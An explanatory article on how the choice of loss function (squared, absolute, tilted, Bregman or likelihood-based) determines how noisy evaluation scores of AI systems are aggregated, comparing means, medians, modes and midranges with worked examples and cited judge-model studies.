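# Choosing a loss function for aggregating noisy evaluation scores of AI systems

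## Noisy scores, loss functions and averages

People who build or buy an AI system usually measure it many times. They run it again on the same task, try it on hundreds of other tasks, and ask several people or other models to grade its output. Each measurement gives a score, which is one number for the system or for one of its outputs. A scorer is whatever produces that number, such as a test run, a task, a human rater, or another model. The scores nearly always differ, but a leaderboard shows one number per system and a training algorithm uses one number per output. An aggregate is a single number or ranking computed from several scores.

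The mean is the usual aggregate, but there are others, and loss functions give a common way to compare them. A loss function assigns a penalty to each possible gap between an estimate and the value it should match. For a given loss function, the aggregate is the number with the smallest total penalty across all the scores. Different loss functions generally give different aggregates, so someone who reports a mean rather than a median has chosen a loss function, perhaps without realizing it.

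### Where the scores come from

The simplest source of noise is variation between reruns. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) can solve a problem once and fail it the next time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. They tested three models in two software frameworks at two randomness settings, with ten runs each, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the randomness to zero did not remove the gap, because the computing hardware and the test environment also vary a little. If a new model beats an old one by two points in a single run, the difference may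 be due to chance.

An agent's score varies more from run to run on a single task than on a whole benchmark. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up programs, an agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average across three runs. The benchmark-wide score had a standard deviation of only 0.6 to 3.9 points, because ups and downs on different tasks partly cancel.

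Tasks are a source of variation in their own right. Even a system that always gives the same answers would score differently on a different set of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance of a score into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Prediction variance comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data variance comes from the choice of questions. Suppose model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. If each question had an even chance of being one that A can answer, A's total would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so a lead of 2 could easily come from the choice of questions. Rerunning both models a thousand times and averaging the scores would reduce the prediction variance but not the data variance.

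Human raters also disagree, and not always because someone made a mistake. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites research that found reproducible disagreement on subjective tasks, with people making different trade-offs between values such as safety and other goods. In that case there may be no single true score for an average to approach. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used 25 human ratings per response and found that model-generated ratings matched human ratings much less well on the responses people disagreed about most.

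Model-generated ratings have become common because they are cheap. A judge is a language model that scores another model's output, and a jury combines the scores of several judges. A judge may give a different verdict when it evaluates the same case again. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, the most consistent judge in *Rating Roulette* (2025) gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

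Reward models are the last source of noise. A reward model learns to predict how good an output is, and developers use its scores to train another model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and had them all score the same responses. The variance among the ten scores averaged above 4 on each of four test sets, which means a score was typically about two points above or below the mean.

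### One example and four averages

Suppose five judges score the same answer out of 10 and give 6, 7, 7, 8 and 0. Outlying zeros like this occur in practice. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which has agents carry out office work in real business software, describes a run that earned zero points on a task where the same model's results varied widely from run to run.

Call the estimate t. Under squared error, the cost of each gap is its square, and the total is

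(6 − t)² + (7 − t)² + (7 − t)² + (8 − t)² + (0 − t)²

The slope of this curve with respect to t is −2 times the sum of the gaps, or −2 × (28 − 5t), where 28 is the sum of the scores. The curve is bowl-shaped, so it is lowest where the slope is zero, which happens when 5t = 28, or t = 5.6, the mean. The textbook chapter *Minimizing Loss* derives the same result without calculus. It rewrites the average squared error as the variance of the scores plus (mean − t)². The variance does not depend on t, and the other term is smallest when t equals the mean.

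Under absolute error, the loss for each score is its distance from t, so the total is |6 − t| + |7 − t| + |7 − t| + |8 − t| + |0 − t|. We can find the minimum by moving t along the scale. *Loss functions*, a set of online teaching notes, explains this method with an ice-cream seller who looks for the spot on a beach that saves the customers the most walking. A small step up from 5.6 moves t closer to four scores and further from one, so the total falls. Between 6 and 7, a step up moves t closer to three scores and further from two, so the total still falls. Above 7, a step up moves t closer to only one score and further from four, so the total rises. The minimum is therefore at 7, the median. In general, the total is smallest where half the scores lie on each side.

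With an even number of scores, more than one number can minimize the total absolute error. For scores of 5, 6, 8 and 9, every number from 6 to 8 does so. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), panels of four judges split evenly on 7.4% to 22.9% of items, and taking the upper end of the minimizing range gave more accurate verdicts than taking the lower end for all but one panel.

Zero-one loss is 0 for an exact match and 1 for any miss, however small. At t = 7 the total is 3, because two of the five scores match. At 6, 8 or 0 it is 4, and anywhere else it is 5. The total is again smallest at 7, this time because 7 is the mode, the most frequent score. The mode stops being useful on a fine-grained scale, where scores of 6.9 and 7.1 count as a complete disagreement.

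A very cautious person might care only about the largest absolute error, which depends only on the lowest and highest scores, here 0 and 8. As t rises, its distance from 0 grows and its distance from 8 shrinks, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at t = 4. This is the midrange, halfway between the lowest and highest scores, although no judge gave a score close to it.

| Estimate t | Sum of squared errors | Sum of absolute errors | Number of misses | Largest absolute error |
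|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (midrange) | 54 | 16 | 5 | **4** |
| 5.6 (mean) | **41.2** | 11.2 | 5 | 5.6 |
| 7 (median and mode) | 51 | **9** | **3** | 7 |

All these losses penalize overestimates and underestimates equally. A tilted absolute loss instead adds α for each point of underestimation and 1 − α for each point of overestimation, where α is between 0 and 1. As t increases, each score below it raises the total loss at a rate of 1 − α, and each score above it lowers the loss at a rate of α. These effects balance where a share α of the scores lies below t, which is the α-quantile. At α = 0.5 this is the median. At α = 0.3, where overestimation is penalized more than twice as heavily as underestimation, the five judges' aggregate is 6. At α = 0.9 it is 8. At α = 0.2 the loss again has a flat stretch, and any number from 0 to 6 minimizes it, which shows how little information five scores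 provide about the low end of the scale.

AI researchers use both means and medians to aggregate scores. The local judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) scored each response three times from 0 to 100, and the final score was the mean. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also uses a plain mean of several judges' scores as its baseline training reward. *Accelerate Bench* reports the median run of three. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, uses the median of three judges but switches to the mean when only two valid judges remain. The stated reason for using the median is that the scores build on decisions about whether an answer meets a requirement. If the verdicts are 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1, the majority view, while the mean is 0.67, a verdict that no judge gave.

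### Three uses of a loss function

So far, we have used a loss function only to turn a list of scores into an estimate. Statisticians also use loss functions for other purposes, and conflating these uses causes much confusion. An estimator is a rule for computing an estimate from data, such as "take the mean". Hennig and Kutlukaya (2007), in *Some Thoughts About the Design of Loss Functions*, distinguish using a loss to define an estimator from using it to grade one.

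Decision theory offers a use between these two, in which the loss helps summarise someone's beliefs. After seeing the data, a person may have a probability distribution over the true value but still need to name one number. The best number is the one with the smallest expected loss under that distribution, which statisticians call the Bayes rule. Suppose a reader of the five scores suspects that the 0 came from a software fault. She assigns a probability of 10% to a true quality of 0, 20% to 6, 50% to 7 and 20% to 8. Squared error now gives the mean of her distribution, 6.3, compared with 5.6 for the raw scores. Absolute error gives 7. The tilted loss with α = 0.2 gives 6, this time with no flat stretch of equally good answers.

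Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that when the loss does not match the summary being forecast, an uninformed forecaster can score better than an informed one. He simulated a volatile asset price and compared two forecasters. One knew exactly how the simulation worked and always forecast the true mean. The other always forecast 0.05 and had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 compared with 0.97. This happened because absolute error rewards forecasts near the median, and the price distribution was so lopsided that its median was less than half its mean. Gneiting recommends either announcing the loss in advance or asking for a specific summary and grading it with a loss that fits.

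Grading an estimator means working out the average loss between its estimates and the true value if it were applied repeatedly to new scores. Hennig and Kutlukaya stress that this is difficult because the true value in an estimation problem usually stays hidden, whereas the outcome of a forecast eventually becomes known. Grading therefore requires a statistical model, a simulation or some scores held back for checking.

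An estimator can be graded with a different loss from the one it minimises, and the estimator that matches the grading loss does not always perform best. If we predict each of the five judges' scores from the other four, the squared errors add up to 64.4 with the mean and 52.75 with the median. The median therefore does better under squared error, even though it minimises absolute error on the data. Both rules miss the 0 by 7 points, so the difference comes from the other four predictions, where the 0 lowers the mean. If a sixth judge also gives 0, the mean does better, with a total of 97.0 against 105 for the median. Hennig and Kutlukaya describe the same reversal when fitting lines to data. A lone outlier favours the robust rule even under squared error, while several outliers in the same place can help to predict one another and favour least squares.

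A rule based on the mean can also beat the median under absolute error. One simulation drew 10,000 samples of 20 points each from an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail, and compared two rules for predicting held-back points. The first used the sample median, the obvious choice for absolute error. The second multiplied the sample mean by log 2, because the median of an exponential distribution is its mean times log 2. The second rule had lower absolute error in 6,617 of the 10,000 samples. Its advantage depends on the distribution being exponential, which nobody can be sure of with real scores.

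### What can be wrong with a score

Noise is the part of a score that varies from one measurement to the next, as in the reruns on SWE-bench Verified. If the noise is independent across measurements, averaging n scores divides its variance by n.

Bias is error in a consistent direction, so averaging more scores does not remove it. For example, human raters tend to find longer answers more helpful (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Averaging the scores of a thousand raters with this habit gives a very precise number that is still too high for a long-winded model. Similarly, a judge that gives an answer the same score every time may be consistently wrong, which is why *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* measures self-consistency separately from agreement with people.

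Heavy-tailed noise produces very large errors far more often than normally distributed noise does. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), one judge scored 312 outputs three times each. The gap between its highest and lowest score for the same output had a median of 0, a mean of 2.58 and a maximum of 25. Normal noise with the same mean gap would almost never produce a gap of 25. Disagreement between models can have a similar distribution. Across 37,614 pairs of responses in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), five preference models mostly agreed closely, but the 99th percentile of their variance was about fifteen times the median.

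Contamination means that some of the scores come from an arbitrary other source and carry no reliable information about the true value. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models label how pairs of sentences relate. His software could not read the model's answer in 28 cases, fewer than 0.1% of the total, so he put in an effectively random label. Contamination on that scale is harmless, but a script that records a crashed judge as a 0 would do more damage.

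Correlation here means that scorers tend to make their errors on the same items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three leading judges from three different companies and found an average correlation of 0.56 between their errors. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

One set of scores can have several of these faults at once. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of those shared failures, the judges chose "contradiction", the right label for only 16.5% of items, so the panel had a common bias as well as correlated errors.

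The 0 in the five-judge example could be a rare, extreme error from a heavy-tailed distribution, or the result of a crash. It could also be the only correct score, if the answer contains a fatal mistake that the other four judges missed. The best aggregate depends on which of these happened, and we can't tell from the five scores alone.

### Five answers to "which loss?"

Hennig and Kutlukaya argue that no calculation can choose the loss function, because judging one choice better than another would already take a loss function. People have to argue for a choice from what they know about the scores and what they want from the result. There are five main positions:

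- Use squared error, and so report the mean, unless there is a strong reason to do otherwise.
- Find out how the noise behaves and use the loss that its distribution implies, which for normal noise is squared error.
- Use a loss that limits outliers, such as the Huber penalty in Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization*, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so that a few corrupted scores cannot pull the aggregate arbitrarily far.
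- Work out what an overestimate and an underestimate would each cost whoever acts on the number, and build the loss from those costs.
- Set the sizes of the scores aside and aggregate ranks, the order in which each scorer or task places the competing systems.

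## The case for squared error and the mean

People who defend squared error as the default argue that it has useful properties that most other losses lack, and that anyone who chooses another loss should know which of these properties they are giving up. They do not claim that squared error suits every set of scores.

### Bias, variance and the number of scores

Squared error splits into two parts that call for different remedies. Let θ be the true quality of an answer, T the aggregate from one batch of scores, and μ the average of T over many batches. Then

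T − θ = (T − μ) + (μ − θ)

Now square both sides and average over the batches. The cross term, 2(μ − θ)(T − μ), averages to zero, because the deviations of T from its own average cancel. This leaves

average of (T − θ)² = (μ − θ)² + average of (T − μ)²

In words, mean squared error equals squared bias plus variance.

If T is the mean of N independent scores that each have variance σ², the variance of their sum is Nσ². Dividing a sum by N divides its variance by N², so the mean has variance σ²/N. Averaging does not change the bias. Suppose each judge overrates answers by half a point on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. One judge then has a mean squared error of 0.25 + 4 = 4.25. Averaging four judges reduces it to 1.25, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 0.5, half of which comes from bias. A hundred judges only reduce it to 0.29. With sixteen judges, it would be better to look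 for the cause of the bias than to pay for eighty-four more judges.

Mean squared error is the sum of squared bias and variance, but mean absolute error does not split this way. Suppose an aggregate comes out as 6 or 8 with equal probability. If the true value is 7, the mean squared error is 1, which is all variance. If the true value is 10, the mean squared error is 10, of which 9 is squared bias and 1 is variance. The mean absolute error is 1 in the first case and 3 in the second. An aggregate that always came out as 7 would have absolute errors of 0 and 3, so the noise adds 1 in the first case and nothing in the second. An evaluation team therefore can't tell how much noise adds to the absolute error without knowing the true value, but it can measure how much noise adds to the squared error, which is the variance, by rerunning the system.

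Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, proved that this clean split is rare. Among continuous losses that are never negative and are zero only for an exact match, only one family splits cleanly, and its only symmetric members are squared error and squared error on a transformed scale. For example, squared error between the logarithms of scores also splits cleanly, but it leads to the geometric mean, which is 4 for scores of 2 and 8, while the ordinary mean is 5. Anyone who uses the split to defend the ordinary mean therefore also has to defend the scale of the scores.

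### The Gauss–Markov theorem

Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805 as a way to fit observations, without a theory of error. In 1809, Carl Friedrich Gauss justified the method with a theory that assumed normally distributed errors. In 1823, he replaced this argument with one that assumed no particular error distribution and measured loss by variance (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Gauss, Carl Friedrich*). He later told the astronomer Friedrich Bessel that he preferred the second argument. Statisticians now call its result the Gauss–Markov theorem.

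Suppose each score equals the true value plus an error, and the errors average zero, have the same variance σ², and are uncorrelated with one another. By the Gauss–Markov theorem, the plain mean then has the smallest variance of any weighted sum of the scores that is unbiased whatever the true value.

The proof is short. The weights must add up to 1, or the sum would be biased. The variance of the weighted sum is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, and for weights that add up to 1,

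sum of w² = 1/N + sum of (w − 1/N)²

The last term is zero only when all the weights are equal. If we gave one of five judges a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.15 each, the variance would be 0.25σ², compared with 0.20σ² for equal weights.

The errors need not be normal or symmetric, and their distributions can differ in shape from judge to judge as long as the variances match. Zero correlation between errors is enough, so they don't have to be independent. These assumptions are weak, but judges who share mistakes violate them because their errors are correlated.

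The plain mean can be a poor choice when judges have unequal error variances. If one judge has an error variance of 1 and another has 4, their plain mean has a variance of 5/4, which is worse than using the first judge alone. Weighting their scores by 0.8 and 0.2 instead reduces the variance to 0.8.

The theorem also compares the mean only with unbiased rules that give each score a fixed weight. This excludes the median, in which a score's weight depends on its rank. It also excludes biased rules, some of which can have a lower average squared error. For example, moving a single score with a variance of 4 halfway towards 5 reduces its variance to 1. If the true value is 6, the squared bias is only 0.25, so the average squared error is 1.25. If the true value is 9, the average squared error is 5, which is worse than leaving the score alone. Finally, the theorem uses variance to compare rules,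 and variance is itself an average squared error, so the theorem gives no reason to accept squared error to someone who doubts it.

### The mean compared with a randomly chosen judge

Another argument does without repeated batches and error distributions. It rearranges the identity from *Minimizing Loss*, with the true value, whatever it is, in place of the estimate t:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the scores − spread of the scores

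where the spread is the average squared distance from the mean. The five judges gave 6, 7, 7, 8 and 0. If the true value is 7, their squared errors are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 49, with an average of 10.2. The spread around their mean of 5.6 is 8.24. The squared error of the mean is therefore 10.2 − 8.24 = 1.96, which is 1.4 squared.

Picking one judge at random gives an expected squared error of 10.2, much worse than the mean's. Whenever the scores differ, the mean has a lower squared error than a random pick would have on average, because the spread is then positive. But the mean can still be further from the truth than most of the judges. Here four of the five judges were closer, and the median was exactly right.

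The blog post *Aggregating for accuracy* proves that no other rule has this guarantee. For any aggregate other than the mean, picking a judge at random has lower expected squared error at some possible true value. For the median of our five judges, that happens when the true value is below about 3.4. If the answer contains a fatal flaw and deserves a 0, the squared error is 49 for the median, 31.4 for the mean and, on average, 39.6 for a random judge.

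The mean is unique only because the proof allows true values of any size. On a scale from 0 to 10, every aggregate between about 4.75 and 6.29, including the mean, is at least as good as a random judge in this example, wherever the true value lies on the scale.

Under absolute error, as under squared error, the mean is never worse than a randomly chosen judge is on average. The median can be worse. In one example where the true value is 0, the median is off by 7, while a randomly chosen judge is off by 5.6 on average. This is therefore a reason to use the mean even for someone who dislikes squaring errors.

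### Why expected benefit requires the mean

The most practical argument for the mean is that it tracks the total. Suppose a company wants an AI system for 100 office tasks. System A saves ten minutes on every task, while System B saves an hour on each of 40 tasks and nothing on the other 60. B saves 2,400 minutes and A saves 1,000, but the median saving is ten minutes for A and zero for B, so a buyer who looked at medians would choose the worse system. The median can also make a system that wastes time overall look useful. A third system could save five minutes on each of 90 tasks and waste 100 minutes on each of the other ten. Its median saving is five minutes, but the company loses 550 minutes by using it.

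The mean gets these cases right because multiplying it by the number of tasks gives the total. We can also add the mean scores on the parts of a test to get the mean total score. Ben Kuhn's *Why squared error?*, a blog post that compares squared and absolute error, points out that this always works for means but not for medians. If a system scores 0, 0 and 9 on the first halves of three tests and 0, 9 and 0 on the second halves, the median for each half is 0, but the median of the totals is 9.

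If a system passes a test nine times out of ten, the mean of its pass-or-fail results is 0.9, but the median is 1, which hides the failures. Kuhn gives a similar calculation for forecasts of an event with a 90% chance: a forecast of 0.9 has an expected absolute error of 0.18, while a forecast of 1 has an expected absolute error of only 0.10. Minimising expected absolute error therefore leads to false certainty, whereas minimising expected squared error leads to the true probability of 0.9.

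Decision theory offers a more general version of this argument. One participant in *Why square errors?*, an online discussion of the same question, argues that rational agents maximise expected utility, not median utility. A commenter on Kuhn's post cites the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem behind this view. By this theorem, anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. A smooth utility function is nearly straight over small ranges, so when the stakes are small, such a person cares about expected amounts of money, time or anything else of value.

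The argument for the mean depends on what the score measures. Minutes saved add up across tasks, but a grade of 8 may not be worth twice a grade of 4. When the stakes are large, the utility function may curve, and the average utility then differs from the utility of the average score.

The expected-value argument concerns the mean of the decision-maker's beliefs about the answer's quality, which can differ from the mean of the judges' scores. The company benefits from the answer only once, even if five judges score it. The reader who suspected a software fault had a mean belief of 6.3, while the raw scores had a mean of 5.6. The argument favours 6.3 for that reader, so it supports averaging the scores only for people whose beliefs match the scores.

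### Why only squared error has right angles

In the geometric argument, the five scores are one point in five-dimensional space. An aggregate t corresponds to the point (t, t, t, t, t), and all such points form a straight line. The sum of squared errors is the squared distance between the scores and a point on that line. A perpendicular from the scores meets the line at the nearest point, where t equals the mean. The gaps between the scores and 5.6 are 0.4, 1.4, 1.4, 2.4 and −5.6, and they add up to zero, which is the condition for a right angle here.

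The scores, the mean and a true value of 7 now form a right-angled triangle, so Pythagoras' theorem gives 51 = 41.2 + 9.8. Dividing by five gives 10.2 = 8.24 + 1.96, the identity from the comparison with a random judge. Kuhn shows that the rule for adding the variances of independent errors is also an instance of Pythagoras' theorem. Wang's split of a benchmark's variance into data variance and prediction variance is another. Evaluators rely on this geometry when they work out how much of the total noise comes from the choice of tasks.

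A reply in *Why square errors?* considers distances that raise each gap to a power p, add the results and take the p-th root. Only p = 2 gives a consistent notion of angle. For other powers, perpendiculars are not defined, and the nearest point may not be unique, as with the median (p = 1) of an even number of scores.

Part of the geometric advantage matters less for evaluation. Kuhn originally wrote that squared error does not depend on how we parameterise a problem, but after a commenter objected, he restricted the claim to changes that preserve lengths, such as rotations. If each answer has separate scores for helpfulness and safety, a rotation would mix them into new quantities that few evaluators would want, so they gain little from a loss that rotations leave unchanged.

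### The other losses that lead to the mean

Squared error is one of many losses for which the mean is the best aggregate. To build another, draw any strictly convex curve φ, which means a smooth curve that always bends upwards. Draw the tangent to the curve at the estimate t. The loss for a score y is the height of the curve above that tangent at y:

L(y, t) = φ(y) − φ(t) − φ′(t)(y − t)

This is a Bregman loss. If φ(y) is y², the loss is (y − t)². If φ(y) is y log y, it is y log(y/t) − y + t, which is not symmetric. An estimate of 4 for a score of 8 gives a loss of 1.55, and an estimate of 8 for a score of 4 gives 1.23.

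The mean still minimises the total loss. For our five judges, the slope of the second loss's total with respect to t is 5 − 28/t, which is zero at the mean, t = 5.6. The same happens for every φ, because the slope of the average loss is always −φ″(t) × (mean − t). The factor φ″(t) measures how sharply φ bends and affects only the steepness of the loss, so the minimum stays at the mean.

Banerjee, Guo and Wang (2005), in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor*, proved that the mean is the best prediction under every Bregman loss. They also proved the converse, that under mild conditions any loss for which the mean is always the best prediction must be a Bregman loss. Statisticians still use the result to decide which losses are fair to someone asked for a mean. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026), for example, covers only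 losses of this kind.

Reasons to use the mean therefore don't by themselves justify squared error. The buyer who needs expected benefits can use any Bregman loss and report the same number. The right-angled split isn't unique to squared error either. *On the Structure of Information* (2024) explains that Bregman losses also divide into one part for the spread of the scores around their mean and another for the distance from the mean to the estimate. With the y log y loss, the five judges' total at an estimate of 7 is 7.14, of which 6.39 comes from the spread and 0.75 from the distance.

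The mean minimizes every Bregman loss, but the choice of loss can change how we rank other aggregates. Suppose one rule gives 4.3 for our judges and another gives 7. The squared errors add up to 49.65 for the first and 51 for the second, so the first looks better. The y log y loss reverses the order, with totals of 7.29 for the first and 7.14 for the second.

If we also require a one-point error to carry the same penalty everywhere on the scale, only squared error remains, up to a constant multiple. The curve φ must then bend equally at every point, so it must be a multiple of the square, possibly plus a straight line that does not affect the loss. Gneiting traces this result to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1971. Requiring equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates of the same size also leaves only squared error.

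Whether errors of equal size should receive equal penalties depends on the score. Raising a success rate from 50% to 51% makes little difference, but raising it from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures. Squared error penalizes a one-point error equally in both cases. The mean also minimizes cross-entropy, the loss used in most language model training. But estimating 98% when the truth is 99% increases cross-entropy nearly sixteen times as much as estimating 50% when the truth is 51%, so someone who runs a system millions of times may prefer it.

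### The mean and the mode of one judge's scores

Experiments have tested which kind of average to use for judge models' scores. When a judge model scores an answer from 1 to 9, it assigns a probability to each of the nine numbers before producing one. Developers usually keep the most probable number, which is the mode and the best choice under zero-one loss. They could instead calculate the mean by multiplying each number by its probability and adding the results.

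Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the two in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They had GPT-4o and three much smaller judges, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, identify the better of two responses. The test cases were 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which all human raters agreed. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point. The judges scored each response separately, scored both in one prompt, or just named the better one. They did each of these with and without chain-of-thought, a short written explanation before the verdict.

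The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges scored each response separately, their accuracy on RewardBench was as follows, in percent:

| Judge | Mode, with chain-of-thought | Mean, with chain-of-thought | Mode, without | Mean, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | **88.0** |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | **79.3** |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | **72.1** |
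| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | **75.2** |

Removing the chain-of-thought raised the accuracy of the mean by 6.5 points on average and that of the mode by only 1.4. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sharpening. Once a judge has written out one line of reasoning, it puts most of its probability on the score that fits, which moves the mean close to the mode. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution was 0.039 with chain-of-thought and 0.103 without it. But when Prometheus had to name the better response directly, removing the chain-of-thought lowered the accuracy of the mean on RewardBench from 69.7% to 48.8%.

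Most of the mean's gain over the mode comes from breaking ties, so the results support squared error less strongly than they appear to. The mode can take only nine values, so it often gives both responses the same score. Without chain-of-thought, this happened in 17% of cases for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. The mean picked the right response in 72% of GPT-4o's ties and 69% of Llama's, whereas a tie counts as half a correct answer. Breaking ties therefore accounts for about 3.7 of GPT-4o's 4.0-point gain and 6.7 of Llama's 7.1.

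The median has the same problem. On the nine-point scale it reached 84.6% for GPT-4o and 73.6% for Llama, far below the mean. When the judges used a 99-point scale, the median trailed the mean by only 1.5 points for GPT-4o and 2.8 for Llama, and the remaining ties explain most of that gap. A mean rounded to the nearest whole number came within a point of the unrounded mean for both judges. The experiment therefore shows that evaluators should keep small differences between scores, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they should square the errors.

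The study also shows a benefit of the mean's linearity. Judges often prefer whichever response comes first, so the researchers asked each question twice, with the responses in opposite orders. With Llama on a three-point scale, taking the mode of each run and then combining the verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench. Combining the two distributions before taking the mode gave 73.1%. The mean gave 73.2% either way, because averaging the two runs' means gives the same result as taking the mean of their combined distribution.

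Wang and colleagues got slightly higher accuracy with a more cautious version of the mean, which subtracts a measure of how far the scores tended to fall below it. Accuracy rose from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama. All four judges in the experiment date from 2024, and it covered only the spread within a single judge's opinion, not disagreement between judges.

### Is squaring merely convenient?

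*Why square errors?* begins with the suspicion that researchers square their errors out of laziness. Absolute error seemed closer to reality and less sensitive to outliers. Kuhn partly agrees. Someone who misjudges a stock's future price loses money in proportion to the error, not its square.

Habit partly explains the use of squared error. Gneiting found that 58 of the 63 papers with forecast evaluations in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* used it. In three surveys of businesses from 1995 to 2007, only 6% to 10% of respondents used squared error, while 44% to 52% used the absolute error as a percentage of the outcome. But business practice is no better guide, because in Gneiting's simulation of asset prices, forecasting a price barely above zero every day minimised the percentage error.

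The oldest argument for squared error is that it makes calculation easy. The slope method that gave the mean of the five judges does not work for absolute error, which has a corner where the gap is zero. According to one reply, least squares also only requires solving linear equations, which should be much faster in large problems. This may matter for fitting a model with thousands of parameters, but a computer can find the median of a thousand scores by sorting them, so the convenience is too small to justify choosing squared error for aggregating scores.

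Minimizing squared error also gives a single answer, whereas minimizing absolute error may give a range of equally good ones. According to the original post, the range is an advantage because it shows that the data do not determine a single answer. That seems right for a panel of four judges who split evenly, but a leaderboard still has to show one number. A tie-breaking rule would be enough to choose that number under absolute error.

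Several replies derive squared error from normally distributed noise, so their case for it is only as strong as that assumption. The reply about angles is correct, but its author concedes that people who have no use for angles can choose another distance. Angles are useful to an evaluator who divides the variance between tasks and reruns, but may not be to a buyer who wants one number for each system.

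The appeal to expected utility is the best of the replies, but Kuhn raises an objection that also applies to it. When a commenter praised squared error for getting expected values right, Kuhn answered that absolute error gets medians right in the same way. The expected value may seem special only because it minimises squared error, which would make the defence circular. Another commenter replied that averages come first, since people used them to share things equally and to find centres of mass long before anyone squared an error.

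The office example justifies the mean without circular reasoning when scores add up, because the company's total saving can be calculated from the mean without squaring anything. Circular reasoning is harder to avoid for grades from a panel of judges, because nobody receives the sum of five opinions about one answer. A defender of the mean then has to argue from the properties of the judges' errors.

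## The case for matching the loss to the noise

On this view, choosing a loss function means assuming a distribution for the errors. Squaring the errors, for example, means assuming they are roughly normally distributed. It is better to study the errors first and then derive the loss from them. One reply in *Why square errors?* states without qualification that any loss implies a distribution for the data and any distribution implies a loss.

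### From a noise distribution to a loss

Suppose that each score is the true value plus an independent error, and that f(e) is the probability density of an error of size e. If the true value were t, the probability of getting exactly the scores we have would be proportional to

f(y₁ − t) × f(y₂ − t) × … × f(yₙ − t)

This product is the likelihood of t. Maximum likelihood chooses the t with the highest likelihood, which is the true value that would make the observed scores least surprising. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum. The method therefore minimises the sum of −log f(y − t) over all the scores, so its loss function is −log f.

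For normal noise, f(e) is proportional to exp(−e²/2σ²), so −log f is e²/2σ² plus a constant. The constant and the factor 1/2σ² don't change where the minimum is, so the matching loss is squared error, and the estimate that minimizes it is the mean.

Laplace noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails than normal noise. Its density is proportional to exp(−|e|/b), where b sets the width, so −log f is |e|/b plus a constant. The matching loss is therefore absolute error, which the median minimizes.

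Under uniform noise, all errors up to some size a are equally likely, and larger errors never happen. The density within that range is 1/(2a), so the likelihood of n scores is 1/(2a)ⁿ if every score lies within a of t, and zero otherwise. If we don't know a, the likelihood is highest when a is as small as possible while still covering every score. This happens when t is halfway between the lowest and highest scores, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of t is the midrange.

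For the five judges who gave 6, 7, 7, 8 and 0, the most likely true value is therefore 5.6 under normal noise, 7 under Laplace noise and 4 under uniform noise. If we knew the errors were uniform and at most 5 points, every value from 3 to 5 would be equally likely. If we instead assumed a limit of 3 points, no value would fit all five scores, so the assumption would be wrong.

These pairs of loss and noise are easy to mix up. *Why square errors?* quotes a 2014 paper by Chai and Draxler, who recommend choosing the measure to suit the distribution of the errors but then pair absolute error with uniform noise. A reply points out that absolute error matches Laplace noise.

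Noise can also multiply the true value instead of adding to it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, needs to know how long its test tasks take skilled people, whose times for the same task vary widely. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) treats each recorded time as the true length multiplied by lognormal noise, meaning noise whose logarithm is normally distributed. The matching loss is squared error between logarithms, which the geometric mean minimizes, so METR uses the geometric mean. METR estimates that ordinary means would make the average times about 25% longer. The lognormal model fitted reasonably well on tasks that several people had completed, which gives the match some support.

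### Gauss's converse

Conversely, Gauss proved that if all the errors follow the same smooth distribution, and the mean is the most likely true value for every possible set of scores, then that distribution must be normal.

Three scores are enough for the proof. Let g(e) be the slope of −log f at e. At the most likely value, the slopes at the three errors sum to zero. If that value is always the mean, then g(a) + g(b) + g(c) = 0 whenever a + b + c = 0. Setting all three errors to zero gives g(0) = 0, and setting only c to zero gives g(−a) = −g(a), so g(a) + g(b) = g(a + b) for any a and b. The only continuous functions with this property are straight lines through the origin, so g(e) = ke for some constant k. The loss is then ke²/2 plus a constant, and f is a normal density.

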